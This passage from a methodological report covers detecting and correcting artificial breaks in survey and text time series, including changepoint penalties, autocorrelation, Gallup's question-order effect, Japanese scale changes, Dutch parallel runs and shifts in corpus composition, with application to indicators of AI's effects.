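where β is the penalty for each break. Without a penalty, the best solution would put every observation in its own segment. The number of possible sets of dates doubles with each extra observation, so checking them all soon becomes impractical. *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011) introduced an algorithm called PELT, short for "pruned exact linear time", which still finds the best solution but discards dates along the way once they can no longer be part of it.

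In the invented series A−B, measured in percentage points, the squared distances from the overall mean add up to 250. Splitting the series after month 20 reduces the sum by 90, to 160. (Dividing 90 by the variance of the series, 6.25, gives 14.4, the same T as before.) PELT will therefore report the break only if the penalty is below 90. But if the penalty is too low, PELT will also report false breaks. Splitting a stretch of pure noise at an arbitrary point reduces the sum by about 4 on average in this series, so with a penalty of 1, PELT would find breaks almost everywhere.

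A common choice of penalty is 2σ² ln n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and n is the number of observations. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), a study of short ecological series, uses this formula and estimates σ from the differences between successive values, which a few breaks hardly affect. For A−B, the formula gives a penalty of about 30, which keeps the real break and rejects most false ones.

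No single penalty suits every series. In *Detection of Undocumented Changepoints Using Multiple Test Statistics and Composite Reference Series*, Menne and Williams (2005) conclude that analysts would ideally adjust the penalty for each series. Trying a range of penalties and reporting which breaks remain is more transparent. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) does this and treats the breaks that remain at the largest penalty as the strongest candidates.

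Bayesian methods can include metadata in the search itself. Li, Lund and Hewaarachchi (2015), in *Multiple Changepoint Detection with Partial Information on Changepoint Times*, give each month a prior probability of containing a break, which is about five times as high for months with a documented change. For example, suppose the prior probability is 1 in 240 for an ordinary month and 1 in 48 for a documented one, and the data fit a break 50 times better than no break. The probability of a break is then 17% in the ordinary month and 52% in the documented one. The method can also treat a break in one series as more likely when another series has one, since moving a weather station often affects both daily highs and daily lows. This would be useful for surveys, because a switch from telephone to web probably affects many questions at once.

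The documented dates do not have to be exact. *Pi-Change* (2026) adds prior information about likely dates to a search for several breaks. In its hardest tests, the 90th-percentile dating error was over 30 minutes for PELT but under 10 minutes for the new method, even when the prior dates were inaccurate. For an indicator of AI's effects, the list of likely dates should include those of new questionnaires and platform rules but not those of AI model launches. A launch may change people's opinions, so marking it as a likely break would increase the risk of removing a real effect.

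### False breaks from autocorrelation

The homogeneity test and the basic form of PELT assume that the noise in one month is unrelated to the noise in the next. But in many series, high values tend to follow high values. This property, called autocorrelation, produces long runs above or below the average that look like steps. In an opinion series, autocorrelation might come from interviewing the same panel members repeatedly, and in a text series from arguments that last for months.

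If the noise in successive months has a correlation of 0.5, the average over a long stretch has about three times the variance it would have if the months were independent. In the invented example, a T of 14.4 would then be equivalent to about 5, too low to count as evidence of a break. *Multiple change point detection based on Hodrick-Prescott and l₁ filtering method* (2025) tests an extreme case, random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. In 1,000 simulated walks without any breaks, PELT with a penalty of 1 found an average of 19 per walk. Both the low penalty and the autocorrelation contributed to these false detections.

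The same problem has affected a debate about global warming. *Changepoint Detection as Model Selection* (Grantham, Clarke and Shi, 2026) describes evidence that warming sped up around 1974 and surged again in later decades. Successive values in the temperature series have a correlation of about 0.53, and once the analysis allows for this, the later surge is no longer statistically significant. It would have to be at least 55% larger to be detectable. The series alone therefore could not establish a later surge, though one may have occurred.

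Subtracting a neighbouring record does not solve the problem of autocorrelation. Lund and colleagues found that the difference between two nearby stations in North Dakota was still autocorrelated. Analysts can instead estimate the autocorrelation, use it to predict each value from earlier ones, and test the prediction errors for breaks. But undetected breaks also make successive values look alike, which inflates the estimate. *Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints* (2021) estimates autocorrelation from the changes between successive values, and finds that PELT then counts breaks much more accurately. *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026) shows that when a record has no autocorrelation, the more of it an analyst assumes, the more real breaks the test misses.

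### What the algorithms found on Reddit

A study of Reddit shows how much the results can depend on these choices. For *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students*, Yüce, Dai and colleagues (2026) collected about 253,000 posts and comments on AI from 26 education communities, covering November 2022 to April 2026. They sorted them into 17 themes, calculated each theme's monthly share of the discussion, and looked for dates when the mix changed.

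PELT found no breaks at any penalty from 5 to 50, which Yüce and colleagues interpreted as evidence that the discussion changed gradually. Two other methods, binary segmentation and dynamic programming, dated the most prominent break to July 2024 and the second most prominent to September 2023. Yüce and colleagues used these dates to divide the discussion into three phases: a crisis over detecting AI-written work, a surge in enforcement, and a turn towards practical uses.

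A simpler explanation for PELT's result is probably that the penalties were too high for the units. If the shares were fractions between 0 and 1, the squared distances would be tiny. Even if all 17 shares had shifted by five percentage points halfway through the 42 months, adding a break would have reduced their sum by only about 0.45, less than a tenth of the lowest penalty. If the shares were percentages, PELT should have found at least one break. Posts about enforcing rules against misconduct rose from 8.8% of the discussion in the first phase to 12.5% in the second, and separating those two phases would have reduced the sum by about 68 for this theme alone. Yüce and colleagues also report no breaks with a second measure of fit, to which this arithmetic does not apply, but they describe its penalties only as an "equivalent range".

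The dates from the other two methods are not strong evidence of sudden change either. Yüce and colleagues set the number of breaks in advance, so these methods would have returned that many dates even for a smooth trend or pure noise. The agreement between the two methods suggests that July 2024 and September 2023 are the best places to divide the series, if it needs dividing at all. Both dates are close to the start or end of an academic year, so the school calendar may explain part of the pattern.

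Newer methods can give error rates for such findings. *Distribution-free inference on the number of changepoints* (2026) calculates a lower bound on the number of breaks. In a test on 1,500 reviews with four changes in the mix of positive and negative ones, the bound was often three or four. *Conformal changepoint localization* (2026) gives a range for the date of a break. When the share of positive reviews fell from 60% to 40% after the 400th of 1,000 reviews, its 95% range ran from the 326th review to the 463rd. In both tests the reviews within each segment were independent, which is rarely true of posts in an online discussion.

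Better statistics would still not show whether a break in the Reddit data reflected a change in attitudes. If one community's moderators banned posts about AI detectors, that theme's share of discussion would drop even if nobody's views had changed. Comparing the community with similar ones could reveal the ban, but similar ones may be hard to find because communities focus on different themes. Enforcement was the leading theme among professors, at 22% of their AI discussion, while career anxiety led among nurses, at 32%.

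### When records are not good neighbours

The pairwise method works for weather stations because neighbouring stations share most of their weather. Among the American stations that Menne and Williams studied, 90% of the correlations with nearby stations were at least 0.8. Surveys and platforms have no equivalent of physical distance for identifying similar records. Even when two polls cover the same country in the same month, the same events may affect the answers to their questions differently.

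For example, Pew's figure for concern was 12 points above Gallup's figure for harm in 2023, 19 points above it in 2025 and 13 points above it in 2026. If the series were long enough to test, the algorithm might report breaks after 2023 and 2025. But the two questions probably measure different things, so subtracting one record from the other does not cancel out real change. If an event raised concern by 8 points in one invented survey and by 5 in another, the difference between them would contain a false step of 3 points, as large as the one from survey A's move to the web.

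Good neighbours for an opinion record are series based on the same question, put to similar people. The European Social Survey comes close to providing these, because its countries share a questionnaire and some switched to web and paper forms before others. Neighbours are harder to find for American attitudes to AI. According to *Pairwise homogeneity assessment of HadISD* (Dunn, Willett and colleagues, 2014), the pairwise algorithm normally needs at least seven neighbours. With six main American series on AI, each would have only five neighbours, and their questions differ. Pew's series also has only six observations since 2021.

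Correcting a record to match its neighbours can also remove real differences between groups. Menne and Williams acknowledge that their method removes local trends, which limits its use for studying the local effects of land-use change. If an analyst used older Americans as the reference series for younger ones, the algorithm could remove the recent divergence in their concern about AI as an error, although that divergence may be one of the effects the indicator is meant to measure.

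### When every record changes at once

Comparing stations cannot reveal a break when the whole network changes at once, as Finland's rain gauges did. Menne and Williams acknowledge this limit, as do Dunn and colleagues. The European Social Survey will face the same problem in 2027–28, when most of its remaining countries stop using interviewers at the same time, so it will have to rely on the parallel run in its 2025–26 round. Comparing platforms will also fail to reveal a shift caused by AI-written text if that text makes posts on every platform sound more cheerful by the same amount.

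A change that affects most of the records can be worse than one that affects all of them. Suppose four of six surveys move from telephone to web in the same month, and the move raises the results of those four by 3 points. Each survey that moved now differs from the two that didn't, giving it a count of two, while each survey that stayed on the telephone differs from four others and has a count of four. The algorithm therefore assigns breaks to the two unchanged surveys and raises their later figures by 3 points relative to their earlier ones. All six series then agree, but they all contain the artificial rise. An analyst could avoid this by checking the metadata before applying any correction.

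A change in method is easier to detect when different records adopt it at different times. About two thirds of the stations in the American volunteer network switched to electronic thermometers, but the switch took several years, so many stations still had unchanged neighbours when they switched. Pollsters who plan to move to the web could agree to switch in different years, so that each can compare its results with surveys whose method stayed the same.

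## Correcting survey series when questions or methods change

To correct a break, the analyst needs to know its size as well as its date. This means estimating how much the offset a(i,t) in the measurement equation changed, then removing that amount from the series on one side of the break. Climatologists estimate the change from neighbouring weather stations. Surveys rarely have a suitable equivalent, so pollsters and statistical offices rely more on experiments, other questions in the same survey, or the behaviour of the series around the date of the change.

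### Political questions before the ladder

On 2 January 2008 Gallup began asking 1,000 Americans a day about their wellbeing. Because it was an election year, interviewers asked about politics before reading out the Cantril ladder question. Deaton (2011), in *The Financial Crisis and the Well-Being of Americans*, found the resulting series very hard to explain. Average life evaluation fell sharply on Election Day. On 6 April 2009 it jumped by an amount that would normally require income per person to more than double, although nothing in that day's news could account for it. Despite the recession, the series was also higher at the end of 2010 than at the start of 2008.

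The order of the questions turned out to be the cause. In early January 2009, Gallup had randomly assigned half its respondents to start with the ladder, while the other half still heard the political questions first. Those who heard the political questions first rated their lives about 0.6 of a rung lower, as much as the average fell over the whole of 2008. Deaton calculates that three quarters of the population would have to lose their jobs to lower the average by that much. On the day of President Obama's inauguration, neither group heard any political questions, and the gap shrank to 0.15, which could easily be chance in two groups of about 500. Gallup interviewed more than 350,000 people in 2008, but a sample that large did not remove the offset.

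On 6 April Gallup added a transition question for the group that heard the political questions. Before reading out the ladder, interviewers asked them whether they were satisfied with their personal life. The gap fell to less than 0.1, which explains the jump on that date. The gap disappeared in August, when Gallup also dropped a question about the way things were going in the country. The World Happiness Report (2013) recommends transition questions but warns that they can have effects of their own. For example, someone who has just thought about their personal life may give more weight to family when rating their life as a whole.

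### Two repairs of the same year

From January 2009, the political questions did not affect the answers of half of Gallup's sample. No such group existed for 2008, so Deaton had to estimate what people would have said without those questions. He used two questions from later in the interview, which asked whether people were satisfied with their standard of living and whether it was getting better or worse.

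He began with the unaffected half of the 2009 sample and fitted an ordered probit, a model for answers that fall into ranked categories. It assumes that each person has an unobserved score on a continuous scale:

y* = x′b + u

Here x contains the person's answers about their standard of living, b contains the weight of each answer, and u is normally distributed noise. Ten cut points divide the scale into eleven intervals, one for each step of the ladder, and people report the step whose interval contains their score. The model therefore gives a probability for each step, and the person's expected ladder score is the average of the steps weighted by these probabilities. Deaton calculated this expected score for everyone interviewed in 2008 and averaged the results by day.

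However, the political questions also affected the answers about standard of living, even though about sixteen other questions came in between. In the random split, people who heard the political questions were 3.6 percentage points less likely to say they were satisfied with their standard of living, so the first correction was too small. Deaton calculated the difference in x′b between the two halves of the split, δ, and recalculated everyone's expected score for 2008 using x′b + δ. This second correction was small compared with the first.

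Together, the corrections delayed the apparent recovery from the recession. Americans' life evaluation had more than recovered by the spring of 2009 in the original series, but in the corrected series it was still below its January 2008 level at the end of 2010.

Gallup published its own revision, based on the same two questions, the results of the split, and respondents' demographics, region and party. The revision raised the average for 2008 from 6.5 to 6.8. It also raised the share of Americans classed as "thriving", based on how they rate their current and future lives, from 45.1% to 48.9%. Gallup tested its model on respondents from 2009 and 2010 who had not heard political questions first, and the predictions were close to their actual answers.

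Gallup's conclusion that the broad trend had not changed is compatible with Deaton's finding. Gallup compared whole years, and 2008 was still the worst of them, while Deaton compared the start of 2008 with the end of 2010. Because 2008 began well and ended badly, its average could be the lowest of any year even though its first month was better than the end of 2010.

It is harder to explain why Gallup's correction of 0.3 is only half the effect in the random split. Part of the reason may be that the political questions were different. During the split, they included a question about the way things were going in the country, while the examples Gallup gives from 2008 are mostly about party and voting. Deaton and Stone (2016), in *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation*, found that people asked about the country's direction rated their own lives lower only if they disapproved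 of it. Questions about voting may have had a weaker effect. However, Deaton found in an earlier analysis that which political questions were asked mattered little compared with whether any were asked. If that is right, Gallup may have corrected too little. An analyst using the 2008 data should probably treat any correction from 0.3 to 0.6 as plausible.

Deaton and Stone's result also means that the offset can change with public opinion even if the questionnaire stays the same. Suppose a survey asks people about AI just before asking them to rate their lives. If more people turn against AI each year, more of them may give their lives a lower rating, and the survey will show a fall in wellbeing caused by the order of its questions. Asking the ladder question first avoids this problem. Questions about emotions seem less sensitive to the questions before them, although in Gallup's survey they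 also came later in the interview. The political questions raised the share of people reporting stress by 1.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on happiness, enjoyment or smiling.

### Fifty years of life satisfaction in Japan

Gallup could still run the old and new versions side by side, but researchers studying the Japanese government's Life in Nation survey could not, because its questions had changed decades earlier. The survey has measured life satisfaction since 1958, and real income per person in Japan rose fivefold between then and 1987. It therefore became important evidence in a dispute about whether economic growth makes people more satisfied.

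The survey offers four answers, but their labels have changed. For *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, Stevenson and Wolfers (2008) had the original questionnaires translated. Until 1963 the top answer was roughly "generally satisfied with life now", and in 1964 it became "completely satisfied". The share of people choosing it fell from 18.3% to 4.4% in one year. In 1970 the question changed from life at home to life in general. In 1992 the survey adopted more symmetrical labels, from "satisfied" to "dissatisfied", and the shares choosing the top and bottom answers both rose.

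de Jonge, Kamesaka and Veenhoven (2021), in *How to Reconstruct a Trend when Survey Questions Have Changed Over Time*, compare five ways of turning these answers into one series. This kind of conversion to a common scale is called scale homogenization.

| Method | How it gives the answers a value | Result for 1958–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks | Numbers the answers from 1 to 4 | Flat trend |
| Expert ratings | Experts score each label from 0 to 10 | Flat trend |
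| Ordered probit | Estimates cut points for each wording | Satisfaction rose with income |
| Scale intervals | Native speakers mark where each answer starts and ends | Flat trend |
| Reference distributions | Matches the answers to those in another survey | Flat trend |

Ranking the answers takes no account of their labels. Calculated from the shares that Stevenson and Wolfers report, the average rank falls from 2.82 in 1963 to 2.63 in 1964, probably almost entirely because of the new labels.

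Expert ratings should have solved this problem but did not. Working from English translations, the experts gave the top label used before 1964 a score of 8.5 and its replacement 7.0. If the new label meant "completely satisfied", its score should have been higher, but de Jonge and colleagues translate it as "sufficiently satisfied", which sounds much weaker. With the experts' scores, average satisfaction falls from 6.1 to 5.5 in 1964 on a scale from 0 to 10. The economist Richard Easterlin used ratings of this kind when he concluded that Japan's growth had not made people more satisfied. On these ratings, the average was 5.8 in 1958 and 5.5 in 1987, but without the drop in 1964 it would have risen by about 0.4.

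The scale interval method avoids translation. Almost 200 students, most of them at a business school in Tokyo, used sliders to mark where each answer began and ended on a scale from 0 to 10. De Jonge and colleagues then found the smooth distribution that best matched each year's answers and took its mean. The students put the lower limit of the top answer at 7.80 for the wording used until 1963 and at 7.81 for the wording that replaced it. The method therefore treats the two top labels as equivalent, although the share of people choosing the top answer fell by three quarters within a year. As a result, most of the artificial drop remains in the series.

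The reference distribution method takes the limits from survey data instead. In 2005 the World Values Survey also measured life satisfaction in Japan, with an estimated mean of 6.45. De Jonge and colleagues set the limits of the Life in Nation answers so that the two surveys gave the same distribution that year, and used these limits for every year back to 1992. To link the earlier wording, they assumed that satisfaction was the same in 1991 as in 1992, and they made the same kind of assumption at the wording changes of 1970 and 1964. This removes the artificial drops, but also any real change between the last survey with one wording and the first with the next. A single year of ordinary economic growth probably has little effect on satisfaction, so the assumption is fairly safe for Japan. It would be much less safe for a survey of attitudes to AI that changed its wording during the 2023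 jump in concern.

### Why dummy variables absorb real change

Stevenson and Wolfers used an ordered probit to calculate a separate satisfaction series for each wording. They then pooled the four series in a regression, with a dummy variable for each wording after the first. A dummy variable is 1 while its wording is in use and 0 otherwise. The result was

satisfaction = −1.67 − 0.26·D₆₄ − 0.54·D₇₀ − 0.59·D₉₂ − 0.063·unemployment + 0.24·log(income)

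where D₆₄, D₇₀ and D₉₂ are the dummies for the wordings introduced in 1964, 1970 and 1992. The coefficient of 0.24 implies that a fivefold rise in income increases satisfaction by 0.24 × ln 5, or about 0.39 standard deviations.

The dummies are meant to remove the effects of wording, but they also remove every other lasting difference between two periods that income and unemployment do not explain. Suppose that in an invented series, a new wording lowers reported satisfaction by 0.2 and rising loneliness lowers real satisfaction by another 0.3. The dummy's coefficient will be −0.5, and subtracting it will erase the effect of loneliness. De Jonge and colleagues give rising divorce and falling fertility as examples of real changes whose effects the Japanese dummies could have removed. Similarly, if a survey changed its wording in early 2023, a dummy for the new wording could remove much of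 the effect of ChatGPT.

Stevenson and Wolfers also set each of their four series to start at zero before pooling them, so the pooled data contain no information about how satisfaction changed from one wording to the next. The rises between periods in their corrected series therefore come from the income coefficient, which depends entirely on changes within each period.

De Jonge and colleagues also object that the cut points may depend on income, which would make satisfaction follow income. This seems to be a misunderstanding, because Stevenson and Wolfers estimated the cut points from the answers and survey dates alone and only brought in income afterwards.

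The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The series from the reference distribution method trends upward under each of the three wordings used until 1991 and downward after that, by roughly half a point in each direction. A straight line through all fifty years is flat because the rise and fall cancel out. Stevenson and Wolfers found the same rise and fall, and attribute most of the fall to unemployment. This is reasonably good evidence that satisfaction rose while Japan was growing quickly, but not that income was the cause. An indicator should show the whole corrected series, because a single trend line can hide a change of direction.

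### The Dutch consumer survey

Statistics Netherlands planned ahead for a similar problem. Its monthly consumer survey asks roughly 1,000 people whether the economy and their own finances have improved over the past year, whether they expect each to improve over the next year, and whether it is a good time for major purchases. Each question's score is the percentage of positive answers minus the percentage of negative ones, and consumer confidence is the average of the five scores.

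*Estimating monthly indicators for Consumer Confidence using Structural Time Series Models* (van den Brakel, Krieg and Smeets, 2025) describes how the office changed several parts of the survey at once in January 2017. It began sampling persons instead of households, and asked people to respond online before trying them by telephone. It also introduced weighting and a prize draw. The old questionnaire first asked whether things were better, worse or the same, and then whether the difference was large or small. The new one offered "a little better" and "a little worse" from the start.

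For three months the office ran both versions, each with about 1,000 respondents a month. The simplest estimate of the discontinuity, the artificial change in a result, is the average difference between the two:

Δ = ⅓ × Σ (new percentage − old percentage)

The redesign raised the share of people who said the economy had improved by 11.4 percentage points. It raised consumer confidence by about 7.4 points, averaged over the five questions. Many people who saw a slight improvement had probably chosen the neutral answer in the old questionnaire. Only the question about major purchases kept its answer options, and it was also the only one to lose positive answers. This suggests that the other changes made the results less positive, and that the new answer options more than offset this on the other questions.

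The parallel run was short, so van den Brakel and colleagues combined it with the monthly series, which goes back to 1986. They used a state-space model, which divides a series into parts that it does not observe directly:

p(t) = L(t) + S(t) + β·x(t) + I(t) + e(t)

Here p(t) is the percentage giving a certain answer, L(t) is the trend, S(t) is the seasonal pattern, I(t) is brief real fluctuation and e(t) is sampling error. The variable x(t) is 0 until December 2016 and 1 from January 2017, so β is the size of the discontinuity. Statisticians call β·x(t) a level intervention. The trend follows two further equations:

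L(t) = L(t−1) + R(t−1)

R(t) = R(t−1) + η(t)

R(t) is the slope of the trend, and the random term η(t) changes it slightly every month. The trend can therefore change direction gradually but cannot jump, so the model attributes a sudden, lasting shift in January 2017 to β. The model has one equation each for the positive, neutral and negative answers. Because the three percentages add up to 100, their discontinuities must add up to zero.

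The variable x(t) is also a dummy, but it causes fewer problems than the Japanese ones because the flexible trend can capture slow changes from any cause. β therefore mainly measures sudden changes at the switch. A real shock in the same month would still distort β.

An algorithm called the Kalman filter estimates all these parts and updates the estimates with each month's data. It needs a starting value for β. A "diffuse" start assumes no prior information about β, so the estimate comes entirely from the series. An "informative" start uses the estimate and standard error from the parallel run.

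| Change in positive answers, in percentage points (standard error) | Parallel run alone | Monthly series alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy, past year | 11.4 (1.3) | 10.7 (3.0) | 11.2 (1.1) |
| Economy, next year | 16.8 (1.2) | 20.1 (3.3) | 17.2 (1.1) |
| Own finances, past year | 8.7 (1.0) | 9.7 (1.2) | 9.1 (0.8) |
| Own finances, next year | 11.1 (1.0) | 12.2 (1.2) | 11.7 (0.7) |
| Major purchases | −4.7 (1.2) | −6.5 (1.8) | −5.1 (1.0) |

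The combined estimate is roughly an average of the other two, each weighted by 1 over its squared standard error. For the first question, this gives (11.4/1.3² + 10.7/3.0²) / (1/1.3² + 1/3.0²), or 11.3, very close to the model's 11.2. The parallel run provides most of the precision, but the monthly series gives similar results on its own, which is reassuring.

### Keeping percentages between 0 and 100

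Statistics Netherlands then had to raise thirty years of old figures to the level of the new ones. Simply adding the same number of points to every month could push a percentage above 100 or, for a negative discontinuity, below 0. van den Brakel and colleagues instead used

adjusted p(t) = p(t) + β × [p(t)·(100 − p(t))] / [q·(100 − q)]

where q is the percentage that the old version gave during the parallel run. The correction is largest when p(t) is 50 and shrinks to nothing at 0 or 100. For example, suppose that q was 40% and β is 11.2. A month with 40% positive answers goes up by the full 11.2 points, but a month with 10% goes up by only 4.2. Values outside the range are still possible if q is close to 0 or 100 and β is large.

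An alternative is to take the logarithm of the ratio of positive to neutral answers, add a constant, and convert the result back, then do the same for negative answers. This guarantees valid percentages, but in years when most people thought the economy had got worse, it lowered the score for that question further, although the parallel run had shown that the redesign raised it. The office therefore chose the first method.

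Both methods rely on a parallel run conducted when consumers were optimistic. Nobody knows how large the discontinuity would have been in a recession, or in 1986. Corrected figures should therefore have a wider margin of error the further they are from the parallel run.

### With a parallel run, a small one or none

van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam (2017), in *Measuring discontinuities due to survey process redesigns*, set out what a statistical office can do in each situation. It should start by checking whether the redesign affects how people answer or only how the office processes their answers. If a pollster only changes its weighting, for example, it can apply the new weights to the old answers and needs no parallel run.

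If the redesign affects the answers, the safest choice is a full parallel run with respondents assigned at random to the old or new version. The office should finish testing the new version beforehand, because any later improvement would make the comparison out of date. It should also compare the two versions as wholes, because measuring the effect of each component would split the sample into more groups and make the estimate of the total effect less precise.

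The office can calculate the necessary sample size in advance. Using the formula from earlier in the report and a standard deviation of 2, it would need about 6,300 respondents for each version to detect a discontinuity of 0.1 on the ladder. Gallup's daily survey could have collected both samples in two weeks, but an annual survey of 1,000 people would be too small. When only the wording or order of the questions changes, the office can randomly split the normal survey's respondents between the two versions without extra interviews.

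A smaller parallel run can still be useful when combined with a state-space model. The Australian Bureau of Statistics wanted to estimate the effect of a redesign on its unemployment figures with a standard error of at most 0.9%. A parallel run alone would have required both versions at full size for 18 months. In simulations, running the new version at half size for 18 months gave a standard error of 1.38%. Adding the time series reduced this to 0.9% within nine months of the switch. With no parallel run, the standard error levelled off at about 1.2%, above the target.

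Sometimes there is no parallel run. In 2005 Statistics Netherlands replaced its crime survey after budget cuts and had no money to run the old and new surveys together. The estimated number of offences rose sharply while the government was trying to reduce crime. The office used a level intervention to separate the effect of the new survey from the real trend, and ran at least a small parallel run for later redesigns of the survey. *Intervention analysis with state-space models to estimate discontinuities* (van den Brakel and Roels, 2010) applied the same approach to a Dutch survey on social participation and environmental awareness.

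An intervention model on its own needs many observations before and after the change, and Pew's series on concern about AI is far too short for that. In the Australian simulations, the estimate took about a year of monthly data to stabilize, so the first published corrections should be provisional. The method also fails if a real shock coincides with the redesign. van den Brakel and colleagues give the example of a financial crisis, and the release of ChatGPT could cause the same problem for a survey about AI. Adding a related series whose method did not change can help, as long as the relationship between the two series stays the same.

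Pollsters who skipped the parallel run can sometimes make up for it later by giving the old version to a random part of a new sample. Gallup, for example, used a split from early 2009 to correct its results for 2008. Such a split measures the effect of the change at the time of the test, which may differ from the effect when the change took place. If it looks doubtful that the effect stayed the same, and the series is too short for a model, the best option is to publish two series and mark the break between them.

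### When the words stay the same and their meaning changes

All these methods compare two versions of a survey, so they do not help when the questionnaire stays the same but people come to understand it differently. If Pew ran its 2021 and 2026 questions in parallel today, it would learn how people now respond to both wordings, but not what they pictured in 2021 when they heard "artificial intelligence".

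People can also change how they use a rating scale, which health researchers call response shift. For example, someone who becomes seriously ill may judge their health by a different standard and give the same rating as before. *Does response shift impact interpretation of change* found that people whose work had changed put more emphasis on relationships when they assessed their lives. It also found that major life events affected broader questionnaires but not certain single-topic ones. The ladder question is very broad, so if AI changes many people's work, it may also change what they mean by a 7.

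Anchoring vignettes can partly correct for changes in how people use a rating scale. These are short descriptions of invented people, whose lives respondents rate on the same scale as their own. One might read, "Maria has a steady job and close friends, but she often worries about paying her rent." Because the description stays the same, a change in its average rating suggests that people are using the scale differently.

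| Invented average rating | 2026 | 2036, stricter use of the scale | 2036, worse lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own life | 7.0 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Maria's life | 6.0 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Difference | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

In the first version of 2036, people rate both Maria's life and their own 0.4 lower, so the fall probably comes from stricter standards. In the second, they rate Maria's life as before and only their own lower, which points to a real decline. With several vignettes, from a very bad life to a very good one, analysts can also check whether people have changed how they use one part of the scale. They can then use a version of the ordered probit that lets the cut points differ between years.

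This works only if people judge Maria by the same standard as themselves, and if the description means the same thing to everyone. The second assumption becomes weaker over time. A steady job that is ordinary in 2026 may be a rare privilege by 2036, and people would then rate Maria's life higher even if they used the scale in the same way. Vignettes also take up interview time and could influence later answers, so they should come after the ladder, and only a random part of the sample needs to see them.

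Fixed descriptions can also help detect changes in what people mean by "AI". Alongside its general question, a survey could ask how concerned people are about specific uses, such as a program that reads X-rays for a doctor to check or a chatbot that gives relationship advice. If concern about "AI" rises but concern about each of these uses does not, people may have started to picture something else when they hear the word. They may also have become worried about a use that is not on the list, so the survey should add new descriptions over time and keep the old ones. Neither kind of description can correct answers from before it was introduced, because the earlier respondents did not rate it.

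## Correcting text records when platforms, users and authorship change

An index of mood in online posts can change for at least five reasons unrelated to people's mood. Different people may start posting, the platform may show them different things, researchers may lose access to some posts, AI may write more of them, and analysts may replace the software that scores them. Each change alters the offset a(i,t) in the measurement equation, and most can also alter the sensitivity b(i). A pollster can give an old questionnaire to half of a new sample for comparison, but nobody outside Facebook can restore last year's feed. Corrections to text records therefore depend heavily on what analysts kept at the time.

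### The surge of distorted thinking in books

In *Historical language records reveal a surge of cognitive distortions in recent decades* (2021), Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues reported that the language of books had come to resemble that of people with depression. They searched more than 14 million digitized books in English, Spanish and German for signs of cognitive distortions, which are inaccurate and overly negative ways of thinking. A team of therapists, linguists and native speakers chose 241 English phrases, such as "everyone thinks" and "I am a". The count for "I am a" includes both harsh labels ("I am a loser") and harmless ones. For each phrase, Bollen and colleagues divided the number of uses in a year by an estimate of the number of sentences published, then expressed the result in standard deviations from the phrase's long-run average. They then took the median across all phrases.

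In American books, the median fell for most of the twentieth century, reached a low in 1978 and then rose to almost two standard deviations above earlier levels. It began rising in Spanish-language books in 1984 and in German-language books in 2007. The German series also peaked around both world wars, which is some evidence that use of the phrases reflects real distress.

Schmidt, Piantadosi and Mahowald (2021), in *Uncontrolled corpus composition drives an apparent surge in cognitive distortions*, objected that the mix of books had changed. They found that words more typical of fiction had risen more in use. Broadstreet's *Friends Don't Let Friends Use Google NGrams* (2021), a blog post supporting them, explains that Google scanned older books in libraries but got newer ones through agreements with publishers, who supplied much more fiction and many reprints. The pronouns "thou" and "thee"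 surged around 2016, presumably because of the reprints. Fiction made up about 5% of the collection until 1975 and about 35% in recent years, according to *The rise and fall of rationality in language* (Scheffer, van de Leemput and colleagues, 2021), which Bollen co-wrote.

In their reply, *A robust surge of cognitive distortions in historical language* (2021), Bollen and colleagues accept that the phrases are about 43% more common in fiction than in English books overall. They calculate that the growth of fiction would have made the phrases 16% more common between 1980 and 2019, much less than the rise they observed. The exact figure depends on which mix of books "overall" refers to. If fiction grew from 5% to 35%, the effect is 14% using the earlier mix and 25% using the later one.

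Their better evidence comes from subtracting all the books labelled as fiction. The surge hardly changed, so fiction alone is unlikely to explain it. But Scheffer and colleagues warn that the remaining books still include some fiction, and the subtraction does not correct for reprints or for a shift from, say, law reports to memoirs. Bollen and colleagues also compared their phrases with 10,000 sets of random phrases, which they believe controls for changes in the mix of books. That would work fully only if the random phrases were as typical of fiction as the phrases they studied, and the random phrases probably were not.

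The earlier decline may be partly artificial too. *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus* found that scientific publications increasingly dominated the collection during the twentieth century, and scientific writing rarely uses phrases like "everyone thinks". Bollen and colleagues dismissed technical writing as an explanation because it could only have lowered their series, but a lower series before 1978 would make the later rise look larger.

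### Holding the mix constant

When analysts know how the mix changed, they can reweight the text to a fixed one. They calculate the index separately for each genre and combine the results in the same proportions every year:

index(t) = Σ w(g)·m(g,t)

Here m(g,t) is the average for genre g in year t, and w(g) is that genre's fixed weight. Suppose a phrase occurs 15 times per thousand sentences in fiction and 10 times elsewhere, and neither rate changes. As fiction grows from 5% to 35% of the collection, the overall rate rises from 10.25 to 11.75. With fiction's weight fixed at 20%, the weighted rate stays at 11.

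On social media, the groups would be ages, regions or topics. Visokay and colleagues could reweight their estimates of AI-written web pages by language, length and type of site because they had counts of all the eligible pages in the archive. Analysts of social media often have to guess users' ages from what they write, using another classifier that makes its own errors. Reweighting also does not correct for changes within each group, and it cannot represent a group that has left the platform altogether.

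Another option is to use text from a single service whose purpose stays the same, which avoids any shift between genres. *Prevalence of Cognitive Distortion Markers in a Suicide Prevention Chat Service* found that distorted language in chats with a Dutch helpline was quite stable from month to month, even during two years of the pandemic. But people contact a helpline when they are already in distress, so the average chat could stay the same while many more people needed help.

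### What the feed shows

Meta, Facebook's owner, began reducing the amount of news in users' feeds in 2021 and ended the policy in January 2025. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) studied reactions, such as likes, to 5.2 million posts from 40 American news organisations. Between 2021 and 2024 the average number of reactions per post fell by about 78%, although the organisations did not post less. Anyone who had used reactions to AI news to measure public interest would probably have recorded a collapse in interest during the years when ChatGPT became popular.

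Talaga and colleagues dated the changes with BEAST, a Bayesian method that estimates when the level or trend of a series shifted and gives a likely range for each date. It found 11 shifts. One, dated to 1 March 2021 (range mid-February to early May), came soon after Meta announced the new policy on 10 February. Other matches are looser. For example, Talaga and colleagues link a shift in April 2020 to the presidential election that November. They also compiled 399 announcements of policy changes by Facebook and Meta over about nine years, an average of one every eight days, so almost any date would have had an announcement nearby.

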